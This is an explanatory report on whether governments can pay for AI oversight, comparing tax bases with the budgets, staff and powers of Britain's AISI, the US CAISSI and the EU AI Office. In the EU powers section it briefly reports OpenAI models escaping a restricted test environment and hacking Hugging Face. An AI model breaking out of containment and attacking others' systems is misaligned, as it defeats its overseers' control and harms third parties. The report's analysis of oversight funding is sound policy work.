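# Whether governments will be able to pay for serious AI oversight

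## How governments raise money and pay for AI oversight

Public bodies oversee AI by testing AI systems, writing rules for the companies that build them and enforcing those rules. Governments pay for most of this work out of general taxation, a large part of which falls on work in rich countries. AI may move income from wages to the owners of capital, and a few countries host most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. A government could then need to supervise AI more while the revenue to pay for it grows more slowly. However, a lack of revenue may not be what limits regulators.

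### Terms

Fiscal capacity is a state's ability to raise revenue. It depends on the state's tax base (the income, spending or property to which a tax applies), its laws, its tax administration and what other states let it tax. Little of this can change quickly. In *The origins of state capacity*, Besley and Persson (2009) modeled taxation and market regulation as choices that past investment constrains. A government that never built the offices and legal systems to collect a tax cannot start collecting it in the year it needs the money. They also found that the capacity to tax and the capacity to enforce law typically complement each other.

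The labor share is the part of national income paid for work, and the rest is the capital share. Capital income reaches people as dividends, interest, rents and capital gains, or stays inside companies as profit. The split depends partly on how the income of the self-employed is classified. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, put the EU's labor share at about 52 percent of value added in 2023, but they count all of that income as capital income, which lowers the figure.

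Economic rent is profit above what was needed to make an investment worthwhile. If an investor would have built a data center for a return of 8 percent and earns 20 percent, the extra 12 percentage points are rent, and a tax on part of that rent would not have stopped the project. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) name monopoly profits in AI and datasets that nobody can replicate as likely sources of rent. They concede that rent is hard to distinguish from an ordinary return in practice.

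### Where revenue comes from

Members of the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, collected taxes worth 33.7 percent of GDP on average in 2023, the latest year with final figures for all of them. The table shows the main sources as percentages of total tax revenue at all levels of government, using figures from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025).

| | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | Corporate income tax | Consumption taxes | Property and other taxes |
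|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 31.3 | 7.7 |
| Canada | 35.9 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 21.9 | 13.5 |
| Germany | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 2.5 |
| Ireland | 31.1 | 15.6 | 21.5 | 26.2 | 5.6 |
| United Kingdom | 30.2 | 19.1 | 9.7 | 30.2 | 10.9 |
| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 16.6 | 11.4 |

Personal income tax is mostly a tax on wages. Across 29 countries, it raised an average of 8.6 percent of GDP, with 6.0 percent of GDP coming from wages and 0.5 percent from capital income (OECD, 2025). Social security contributions average 8.8 percent of GDP. Adding these to the income tax on wages gives nearly 15 percent of GDP, or a little over two fifths of all tax revenue, though this sum is rough because the two averages cover different groups of countries. Governments' dependence on taxing labor is not fading quickly. Capital income's share of personal income tax rose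 in 18 of 28 countries between 2011 and 2023, but average tax revenue reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, and the OECD (2025) attributed the rise to taxes on labor.

The US federal government relies on taxes on work more than most governments do, because it has no value-added tax. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that about three quarters of its revenue comes from labor. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* gives 84 percent, but that figure includes all individual income tax, about a fifth of which comes from business and investment income.

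Poorer countries have a different problem because they collect much less tax to begin with. In 2023, tax revenue was only 13 percent of GDP in low-income countries and 19 percent in middle-income countries, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. Both groups raised more than half of it from goods and services, so falling wages would hurt them less directly, through lower spending. Many also depend more on company profits. Across 135 jurisdictions, corporate tax supplied 17.3 percent of revenue on average in 2023, according to OECD data reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

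### What happens to $100 of wages

Suppose a firm spends $100 on an employee's work and then replaces the employee with an AI service. How much tax the state loses depends on where the $100 goes.

For illustration, this example uses average EU tax rates for 2023, as Bastani and colleagues calculate them: 37.0 percent of labor income, 19.6 percent of capital income and 16.4 percent of consumer spending. It assumes that whoever receives the money spends everything left after income tax in their own country.

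| Where the $100 goes | Tax on income | Tax on spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $37.00 | $10.33 | $47.33 |
| Profit at home | $19.60 | $13.19 | $32.79 |
| Profit booked abroad | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Lower prices, before customers spend the saving | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Taxed as domestic profit, the $100 still yields more than two thirds of the old tax. The $14.54 shortfall comes from the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital, which varies widely between countries. Bastani and colleagues find a gap of about 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and 29 in Slovakia. A government can narrow the gap by law.

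The state loses all of the revenue if the firm pays the $100 to an AI company that books its profit in another country. The payment is a business cost, so the firm's own taxable profit does not rise, and the AI company's owners pay tax and spend their money elsewhere. A top-up tax under the global minimum tax might recover some revenue, though not necessarily for the country where the employee worked. Most real cases will be mixed. For example, if a firm pays $40 to a foreign supplier and keeps $60 as domestic profit, the state collects about $20.

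Competition can also remove the $100 from the tax base. If the AI service costs almost nothing to run and every rival has it too, the firm must cut its prices by $100, leaving no wage or profit to tax. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, says that gains of this kind escape taxation altogether. This is correct for the price cut itself but too strong for what follows, because customers now have $100 to spend on something else. If they buy goods or services made at home, the money becomes another worker's wage or another owner's profit, and the state recovers between $33 and $47, which it does not if they buy imports.

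The example also leaves out what the employee does next. If she finds a new job at the same pay, the government gets her $47 back, and any tax on the new profit is a gain. AI can therefore raise total revenue, though it may still strain a budget. Bastani and colleagues modeled an EU economy in which machines take over a further 5 percent of private-sector tasks and 2.5 percent of public-service tasks, while everyone stays employed. Output grows by 12 percent, wages by 2.8 percent and capital income by 23 percent. Tax receipts rise, but more slowly than the economy. The deficit widens by 0.87 percent of value added if public services expand to meet demand, and shrinks by 1.54 percent if governments hold services at their present level. Even with services held level, the deficit can widen if foreigners own the new capital. The paper presents these results as scenarios, not forecasts.

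Other estimates range from almost no revenue loss to a severe one. In six scenarios for an average OECD country, Ieong and colleagues found ten-year revenue roughly flat at best and 15 percent lower at worst, or 28 percent lower after subtracting the cost of supporting displaced workers. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) replies that the US labor share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year before revenue fell at all. ITIF looks at whether revenue falls in dollars, while Bastani and colleagues look at whether it keeps up with the economy, so both can be right. The second test matters more for a regulator, because the salaries it must match rise with the economy.

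### How the money reaches a regulator

A legislature usually funds an agency by appropriation, a grant of money for a set period, most often a year. In the United States, an authorization only permits such a grant, so an agency with an authorization but no appropriation has nothing to spend. Appropriations fund both the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's AI testing center (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026).

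The main alternative is a supervisory fee, a charge on regulated firms that pays for their regulator. With a fee, the regulator doesn't have to compete for public money each year. The legislature still has to create the fee, and the regulator's income then depends on the industry it supervises.

That contest is uneven because governments owe interest to their creditors and pay most pensions and health benefits under standing law, while most US agency budgets are discretionary spending that Congress must vote on each year. The fixed claims are also growing. In the OECD's *Governments reforming tax systems to boost growth* (2026), Secretary-General Mathias Cormann cited debt costs, ageing and defense, and added that "revenue collection is not keeping pace". Ageing raises spending and could also lower the average ratio of tax to GDP by one percentage point by 2060, according to an OECD paper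 summarized by the trade site RegFollower (2026). The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that US federal debt would keep rising even with strong growth from AI.

AI oversight costs little compared with tax revenue or deficits. A hypothetical country with a GDP of $1 trillion would collect $341 billion in tax at the OECD average, and an AI regulator costing $100 million a year would use about 0.03 percent of that. The wider deficit in the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, about 0.79 percent of GDP, would be $7.9 billion, or nearly eighty times the regulator's budget. The government could still afford the regulator, but it would be looking for $7.9 billion in savings or new taxes, and a young agency without pensioners or patients to defend it would be easy to cut.

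### What serious oversight requires

Serious oversight requires staff who can test frontier models, computing power to run the tests, legal powers to demand access and order changes, and people to enforce those orders. Legal powers cost almost nothing to grant, so a state may well have them but lack the rest.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight of AI research and development as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. It distinguishes an organization's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, since people may leave that capacity unused because of cost or negligence. The same distinction applies to governments, which can pay for oversight capacity and still fail to use it.

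Published criteria for assessing national regulators emphasize funding. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes a strong regulator as one with expert staff, a plan to recruit and keep them, and substantial, long-term funding that the government may not divert to other uses. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include a permanent body, public budgets with earmarked money for national AI safety institutes, and a published inspection report from an audit body. The inspection report is stronger evidence of oversight than the budget, because a budget line shows only that a government meant to hire.

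Hiring may be harder than raising money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that governments struggle to recruit technical specialists in general, and that few fields have fiercer competition for talent than AI. In Europe, EU institutions and member states are competing for the same people. Where civil-service pay scales cap salaries, a larger budget lets an agency create more posts but not necessarily fill them.

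### Three conditions

Tax revenue can pay for this kind of oversight only if taxable income arises within the state's jurisdiction, the state can collect the tax, and the legislature chooses to spend the money on oversight.

How much profit a government can tax depends mainly on geography and on how companies arrange their affairs. Ireland can tax a great deal of profit that multinationals earn from customers elsewhere, while a country that buys its AI services from abroad may lose the work without gaining any profit to tax.

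Collecting taxes depends on law, administration and the consent of other states. Governments have shown some ability to tax profits that stay in the country. The OECD's *Revenue measures* reports that nine countries announced, introduced or raised special taxes on particular industries or on large companies' profits in their 2025 and 2026 budgets, and Poland raised its rate for banks from 19 to 30 percent. Korinek and Lockwood would shift the tax burden toward consumption, which a state can tax wherever the seller is based, if its tax office can make foreign sellers pay. The Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world* argues that existing taxes might cope with much of the disruption, and that the main difficulty is large monopoly profits that flow offshore, most likely to American technology companies.

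A legislature can underfund AI oversight even when it has enough money. If an AI regulator lacks staff while the treasury reports record receipts, the problem is political, and a new tax would not solve it. If receipts stagnate while companies and households spend more and more on AI, the state either cannot tax the money involved or is failing to collect what it is owed. Supervisory fees complicate this diagnosis because a state can charge a company for permission to sell a model in its market even when the company books its profit elsewhere.

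## The British and American AI testing institutes

Britain and the United States each have a small public body that tests advanced AI models. Britain's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department. Both rely on companies to give them access to models voluntarily, and neither can order a company to change or withdraw a model.

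Britain's AISI has a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, even though the United States has the larger economy and most of the companies that build frontier models. This suggests that a shortage of revenue is not what holds oversight back.

### CAISSI's budget

Congress appropriated $1.85 billion to NIST for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. That April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 25 other organizations, including a software trade association, asked House appropriators for more. Their letter (ARI 2026) put NIST's money for AI research and measurement at $55 million, including $10 million for CAISI. Congress granted "up to" that $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*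 reports that the center had received the same sum in each of the two previous years. Its budget therefore stayed flat while the models it tests became far more capable.

For fiscal 2027, the White House asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). NIST's figures for 2026 are about $1 million higher than those in ARI's letter. The money would pay for testing commercial AI systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analyzing frontier models from China.

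The increase stands out because the same request would cut NIST as a whole to $854 million. About two thirds of that cut comes from one-time projects that members of Congress had added for 2026, but the laboratories would lose money too. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives no program except AI more than an adjustment for inflation. Quantum science would fall from $90 million to $62 million and biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million.

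By mid-June, House appropriators had proposed $725 million for the laboratories, about $4 million less than the White House wanted. NIST's summary has no separate line for CAISSI. The laboratories could still pay for the whole increase the White House proposed for CAISSI, but only if NIST made nearly all the cuts proposed elsewhere. House appropriators also put $275 million, sixteen times that increase, into the same account for projects that members of Congress had picked. NIST listed no Senate figure at that stage, and the two chambers still had to reconcile their versions. In November, after fiscal 2027 had begun on October 1, the Associated Press still gave the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

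Members of Congress have also introduced bills to authorize money for the center. The main one, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because, Roll Call reports, he could not say exactly how much the center needed. The committee's Republican chairman supports a higher figure, and FedScoop reports that its senior Democrat would have voted for the $100 million. *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would authorize $10 million for 2027, which is what the center already has.

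The two bills appropriate no money. They would mainly protect the center's existence, since a center established by statute is harder to close or redirect than one created by a department's decision.

### CAISSI's leadership and independence

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press article published by ABC News on November 8, 2026, describes the center's condition. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. The center has stopped publishing its research, including its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

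Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that officials at the center had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

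A center that answers to the White House may well get $28 million and still publish nothing, which would leave outsiders no way to judge its work. Private testing has some value, because a company can fix a flaw the center reports in confidence. But a legislature deciding whether to regulate, or a hospital deciding whether to use a model, needs to see the results.

These problems come from how the government has run the center, and more money would not have prevented them. Posting a finished report on a website costs almost nothing, and a director's salary is a small part of even a $10 million budget.

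Lieu's bill has one remedy, a confidential channel through which staff and outsiders could report violations of scientific-integrity rules. The bill would not let the center demand data, and it would bar any government body from regulating a company with information that the company shared with the center. Companies may share more under those terms, but if the center found a serious danger in a company's files, no regulator could act on that information.

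### AISI's budget and staff

The British government set up AISI's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023 with £100 million. In June 2025 the government's multi-year spending plan gave AISI £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports. That is £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26, according to DSIT figures.

Before the latest increase, AISI was heading for a small cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy as much as about £57 million did in 2026/27, and AI researchers' pay may well rise faster than prices. Still, with four years of planned funding, AISI can offer researchers jobs that should still exist in 2029, which is an advantage over CAISI, which gets its budget one year at a time.

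On October 24, 2026, four days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is half as much as the whole four-year plan. The announcement does not specify which years the money covers. Spread over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year. Spent in a single year, it would raise the budget to £180 million, which would then fall back to £60 million. That would suit buying computing power much better than hiring staff.

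*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the Budget's funding for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's £120 million is less than a quarter of that £500 million, and most of the rest pays for other things, such as finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

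AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. NIST's budget papers list 93 posts and $56 million for all of its AI programs together. If CAISSI's share of the posts matches its share of the money, it has about 18 posts, though this is only a rough estimate. The requested increase would add 34 more.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026, about the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves, and published the letter the next day at his request (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed, though with high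 uncertainty, that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Governments pay testing institutes to give this kind of advice. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. On the same day, AISI published its *Technical primer*, which explains to general readers how companies use AI to build AI and what evidence would help governments keep track of it.

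AISI and CAISSI have similar legal positions, although AISI may look more independent. AISI is a directorate of a government department, so ministers control its budget and could stop it from publishing. Its freedom to publish depends on political goodwill, as CAISSI's did before its reports stopped. The letter is weak evidence of independence because its message suited the prime minister, who plans to make AI safety the leading subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A better test would be whether AISI published a finding that embarrassed the government, such as that a model ministers had just bought for the health service was unsafe.

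AISI's workload is growing along with its budget. The Prime Minister's Office has promised AISI's expertise to other countries, offered independent evaluations to AI companies, and given AISI new international standards to draft. Part of the £120 million will therefore pay for new work.

### Pay and computing power

Both institutes recruit from the same small group of people as the companies they test. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop, his answer was an organization that attracts talented people for "tours of duty", a few years of public service between better-paid jobs.

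In 2025 AISI advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, or about $87,000 to $195,000. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, advertised some research posts in the United States at $315,000 to $560,000, before any shares in the company. This comparison overstates the pay gap for people who want to stay in London, where salaries are generally lower, and understates it for senior researchers, whose shares can be worth more than their salaries.

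Closing the pay gap would be expensive for an institute but cheap for a state. Paying 100 researchers an extra $300,000 each would cost about £22 million a year, more than a third of AISI's planned £60 million. If the new £120 million arrives over three years, it would cover the raise with money to spare. Pay rules are a political constraint more than a financial one, because a government that relaxed them would have to accept officials who earn far more than the prime minister and complaints from other departments whose specialists want the same treatment.

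Neither institute could match the companies' computing budgets. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, which is 500 times CAISI's entire annual budget, and spending has grown since. Testing a finished model takes much less computing than developing one, so a testing institute does not need to keep up. But it does need enough to run long tests many times, since a dangerous behavior that appears in one run out of a hundred will probably not show up in the first ten. Such tests become more expensive as AI agents take on tasks that last for days.

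### Model credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is also accepting computing power from AI companies. The October package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI, that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, with technical support. Both companies will also give the lab "trusted access" to their models.

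A model credit lets the holder use a company's models without paying, up to a stated value at the company's own prices. The lab cannot use credits to pay a biologist or to buy from a rival supplier. Credits also cost the donor less than their face value. If a company spends 40 pence serving each pound's worth of use, £100 million in credits costs it at most £40 million, because unused credits cost it nothing. The lab's £300 million headline figure therefore combines £100 million that it can spend freely with up to £200 million in credits that it can use only with the donors.

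The case for accepting the credits is strong in the short run. The lab cannot do its work without frontier models, and the British government owns none. At list prices, the usage on offer would cost twice the government's whole contribution, so the credits free public money for scientists and equipment. Access may matter even more than price, because AI companies restrict what ordinary users can ask about dangerous pathogens, and this blocks some answers that researchers need to develop countermeasures.

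The main arguments against the credits are dependence and conflicts of interest. Once the lab has built its software and working methods around two companies' models, switching will be costly, and when the credits run out the government must pay or scale back. AI minister Kanishka Narayan warned in the HM Treasury announcement of the same package that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The government will also be taking a gift from companies whose models AISI tests and which Parliament may want to regulate. Even without a threat from either company, officials could see that a harsh report might affect the next round of credits.

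On balance the lab has good reason to accept the gifts, because it develops defenses and does not judge the donors' products. The conflict of interest would be much worse if AISI depended on such gifts. Free access to a model for testing is different, because testers need it to do their work. The lab will also study biological risks that advances in AI make possible, however, and its donors may not welcome some of its findings. Its status as an independent non-profit helps a little. Published terms that give donors no say over publication would help more, as would a reserve of public money for buying models elsewhere. The Cabinet Office says that a scientific advisory committee will draw partly on industry, so the choice of its members matters too.

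Credits are also a poor substitute for tax revenue, because the company, rather than the government, decides how much to give and what it can be spent on, and the company can stop giving.

### Each budget as a share of revenue

The British government raises roughly £1.1 trillion a year in tax. The US federal government took in about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025. The table shows each budget, actual or proposed, as a share of these rounded totals.

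| Budget | Amount per year | Per million of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | $1.90 |
| CAISSI, Obernolte's bill | $20 million | $3.80 |
| CAISSI, White House request for 2027 | $28 million | $5.40 |
| CAISSI, Obernolte's estimate of its needs | $100 million | $19 |
| All AI work at NIST, fiscal 2026 | $56 million | $11 |
| AISI, planned for 2026/27 | £60 million | £55 |
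| AISI, if the £120 million covers three years | £100 million | £91 |

AISI costs about 0.0055 percent of British government revenue, and CAISI about 0.0002 percent of US federal revenue. Someone who pays £10,000 a year in British taxes contributes 55 pence to AISI, and someone who pays $10,000 in US federal taxes contributes 2 cents to CAISI. Britain spends nearly thirty times as much relative to revenue, and about eight times as much in dollars, at the exchange rate of $1.34 to the pound implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Including state and local taxes in US revenue would make the American share smaller.

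The comparison is somewhat unfair to the United States. NIST does other AI research outside CAISI, some of which would fall under AISI in Britain, and the US energy and defense departments have their own AI specialists. But even if all of NIST's AI work counted, Britain would still spend about five times as much relative to revenue.

### Why the budgets differ

Revenue does not explain the gap. At AISI's share of national revenue, CAISI would have about $280 million a year, and even Obernolte's $100 million would be less than 0.002 percent of federal receipts. CAISI competes for discretionary spending, which is under pressure, but Britain's finances are also tight. The UK government's *Budget 2026* (2026) doubles a surcharge on bank profits for 15 months to help fund immediate support for households and businesses, and AISI still got its increase. In Washington, House appropriators added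 $275 million for favored projects, so the account had room for another $17 million.

Political choice explains most of it, though hardly anyone in the debate has argued for keeping the center at $10 million. The White House asked for more money, leading members of both parties support an increase, and ABC News reports that OpenAI asked for one too. Funding stayed at that level because no one with control over the budget treated the matter as urgent enough to settle. Obernolte withdrew his amendment to wait for a better estimate, and the appropriators had hundreds of other claims to consider. In Britain, the prime minister and the finance minister took up AI safety themselves, and their decision was enough to secure funding because the government normally controls Parliament.

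Political choice also explains what has happened to the center since April, including the loss of two directors, the silence about its results and the new line to the White House. Those problems may do more harm than the small budget. For example, the public would learn more from a center with $10 million that published its tests than from one with $100 million that did not.

Hiring is a secondary constraint. NIST may hire only a limited number of "critical technical experts" under special recruitment rules. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment as well. Lieu's bill would extend the special rules for two more years. Hiring restrictions would slow the center if it suddenly received $100 million, but they cannot explain a $10 million budget, because AISI recruits from the same companies and has hired more than 100 technical staff for far less than those companies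 pay.

NIST's staffing figures also suggest that competition from AI companies is only part of the problem, and that something across the whole institute was keeping posts empty. In 2025 its programs in AI, quantum science and biotechnology had 385 posts but only enough staff to fill 319 of them full time, or 83 percent. The proportion was the same across all the research programs in that account, which include fields such as fire safety and neutron research, where few AI companies are trying to hire. If Congress grants the $28 million, the 34 new posts will directly test how much hiring limits the center. NIST expects them to provide the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in the first year.

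## The EU AI Office and the national AI Act authorities

Regulators in the European Union can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, whereas the British and American testing institutes can test a model only if its developer agrees. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, splits enforcement between the AI Office in Brussels and national authorities in the 27 member states, whose resources vary widely. The AI Office has strong powers but few specialists. By June 2026, ten months after the legal deadline, only nine states had appointed all the required authorities.

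### Who enforces what

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products people and organizations use. The AI Act places the heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit.

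In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for several kinds of system even when one company made both the model and the product. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, and some systems provided by police forces, border agencies and banks.

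The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. If a Belgian start-up builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a Belgian authority supervises the tool.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The slow states thus helped to delay the rules even in states that had set up their authorities on time.

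### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. It now can, although developers of models released before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The office can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

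For the systems it supervises, the office can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. A company that refuses an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover.

These powers still have gaps that more funding could not close. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the AI Office could act, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

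Enforcement will bring the office little money of its own. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, but fines on the systems the office supervises go into the EU's general budget. The Omnibus lets the office recover the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff costs, from a company that breaks the rules on those systems. That money arrives only after the office has proved its case, so it cannot pay for the people needed to find the violation. A regular supervisory fee, such as the one large platforms pay under the Digital Services Act, has no such delay.

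### The AI Office's staff

The office has grown quickly. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on implementing the AI Act, according to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) called for more than 200 people to work on implementation. By mid-2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave the mid-2026 figures in a reply to a member of Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

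The size of the AI Office's safety unit matters most for overseeing frontier models, because much of the rest of the office does other work. The office's European Commission web page lists units for AI innovation and for excellence in AI and robotics alongside those for safety and compliance. Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The AI Office's safety unit has fewer than half as many people in total, although it supervises every developer that sells a frontier model in the EU.

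The office is adding 38 people, according to Fortune (2026), but they may not relieve the safety unit much. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it estimated that the new work on AI systems would need 53 full-time staff, 38 of them new and 15 moved from other tasks. The new work would therefore take all 38 hires, leaving none for testing models. The law as adopted calls for enough "permanent personnel" with technical expertise, but the Commission planned to fill all 38 positions with external staff, mostly on contracts.

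Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly underresourced. It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, about four times as many as the safety unit has now.

### What the AI Office costs

The Commission put the cost of the new work at €7.7 million in 2027:

| Item | Cost in 2027 |
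|---|---|
| 48 external staff | €4.86 million |
| 5 officials | €0.94 million |
| Other administrative costs | €1.45 million |
| Operating costs | €0.50 million |

Nearly all of this money was to come from other parts of the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for the development and spread of digital technology. For 2027 the Commission planned to take most of it from the programme's AI budget, which would shift a little money from promoting AI to supervising it.

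These figures imply about €101,000 a year for each external employee and €188,000 for each official. At those rates, the office's 140 staff in mid-2026 would cost between €14 million and €26 million a year, not counting computing power and outside contractors. The draft EU budget for 2027 is nearly €200 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU executive proposes nearly €200b budget as crises reshape 2027 priorities*. Even at the higher figure, the office's staff would take about €130 of every million euros of that budget.

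Hiring another 120 people would be enough to reach Pour Demain's target and would cost about €12 million a year at the rate for external staff. Experienced AI researchers would cost more, but the total would still be tiny for the EU.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blames the office's trouble hiring on low pay, slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities. More money would help with pay only if the Commission also changed its salary rules, and it would not help with the other two. Money is still part of the problem, since The New York Times found that staffing and budget limits had both hampered enforcement. But the Commission sets its own recruitment procedures and decides how to divide its staff, so it could have given the AI Office more people without new revenue.

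### What member states must provide

Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems and can order changes or impose fines. It must also appoint at least one notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify certain high-risk systems. *Art. 70 AI Act*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires both to act independently and impartially and to have adequate money, staff and infrastructure. The Act sets no minimum budget, but states must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' resources.

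States had until August 2, 2025, to make these appointments. On June 17, 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, counted nine states that had appointed both kinds of authority. Twelve had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two appointments, and six had appointed neither. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a national contact point for only eight states in April 2026, and three of those awaited final approval.

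Lack of revenue does not explain which states were late. The nine states that had finished included Hungary, Lithuania and Slovenia as well as Denmark and Finland. Austria and Belgium, two of the EU's richer members, were among the six that had appointed no one, along with Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden were still working on legislation. Many of these governments planned to spread the work across several existing regulators, so they had to settle which regulator was responsible for what. Cyprus instead gave all the roles to its communications commissioner.

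Appointing an authority is also weak evidence of capacity. Ireland met the requirement by naming 15 existing bodies, and Hungary did so by naming its minister for enterprise development, which fits poorly with the duty to be independent. Spain, by contrast, counted as only partly ready although it has had a dedicated AI supervisory agency since 2023. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a total that averages more than 70 per country. Most of these are almost certainly existing regulators with AI added to their duties, and they may have no one who understands it.

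### The same team in Germany and Bulgaria

These counts don't show how many authorities have new funding. If Germany and Bulgaria each set up a team of 40 people at the Commission's rate for external staff, each would pay about €4 million a year, which would be a heavier burden for Bulgaria's smaller economy.

| | Germany | Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|
| Annual tax revenue, roughly | €1.6 trillion | €30 billion |
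| Cost of the team | €4 million | €4 million |
| Cost per million euros of revenue | €2.50 | €130 |

The cost to Bulgaria would be more than fifty times as large a share of tax revenue. That share would still be only 0.013 percent, and the government could find the money if it wanted to.

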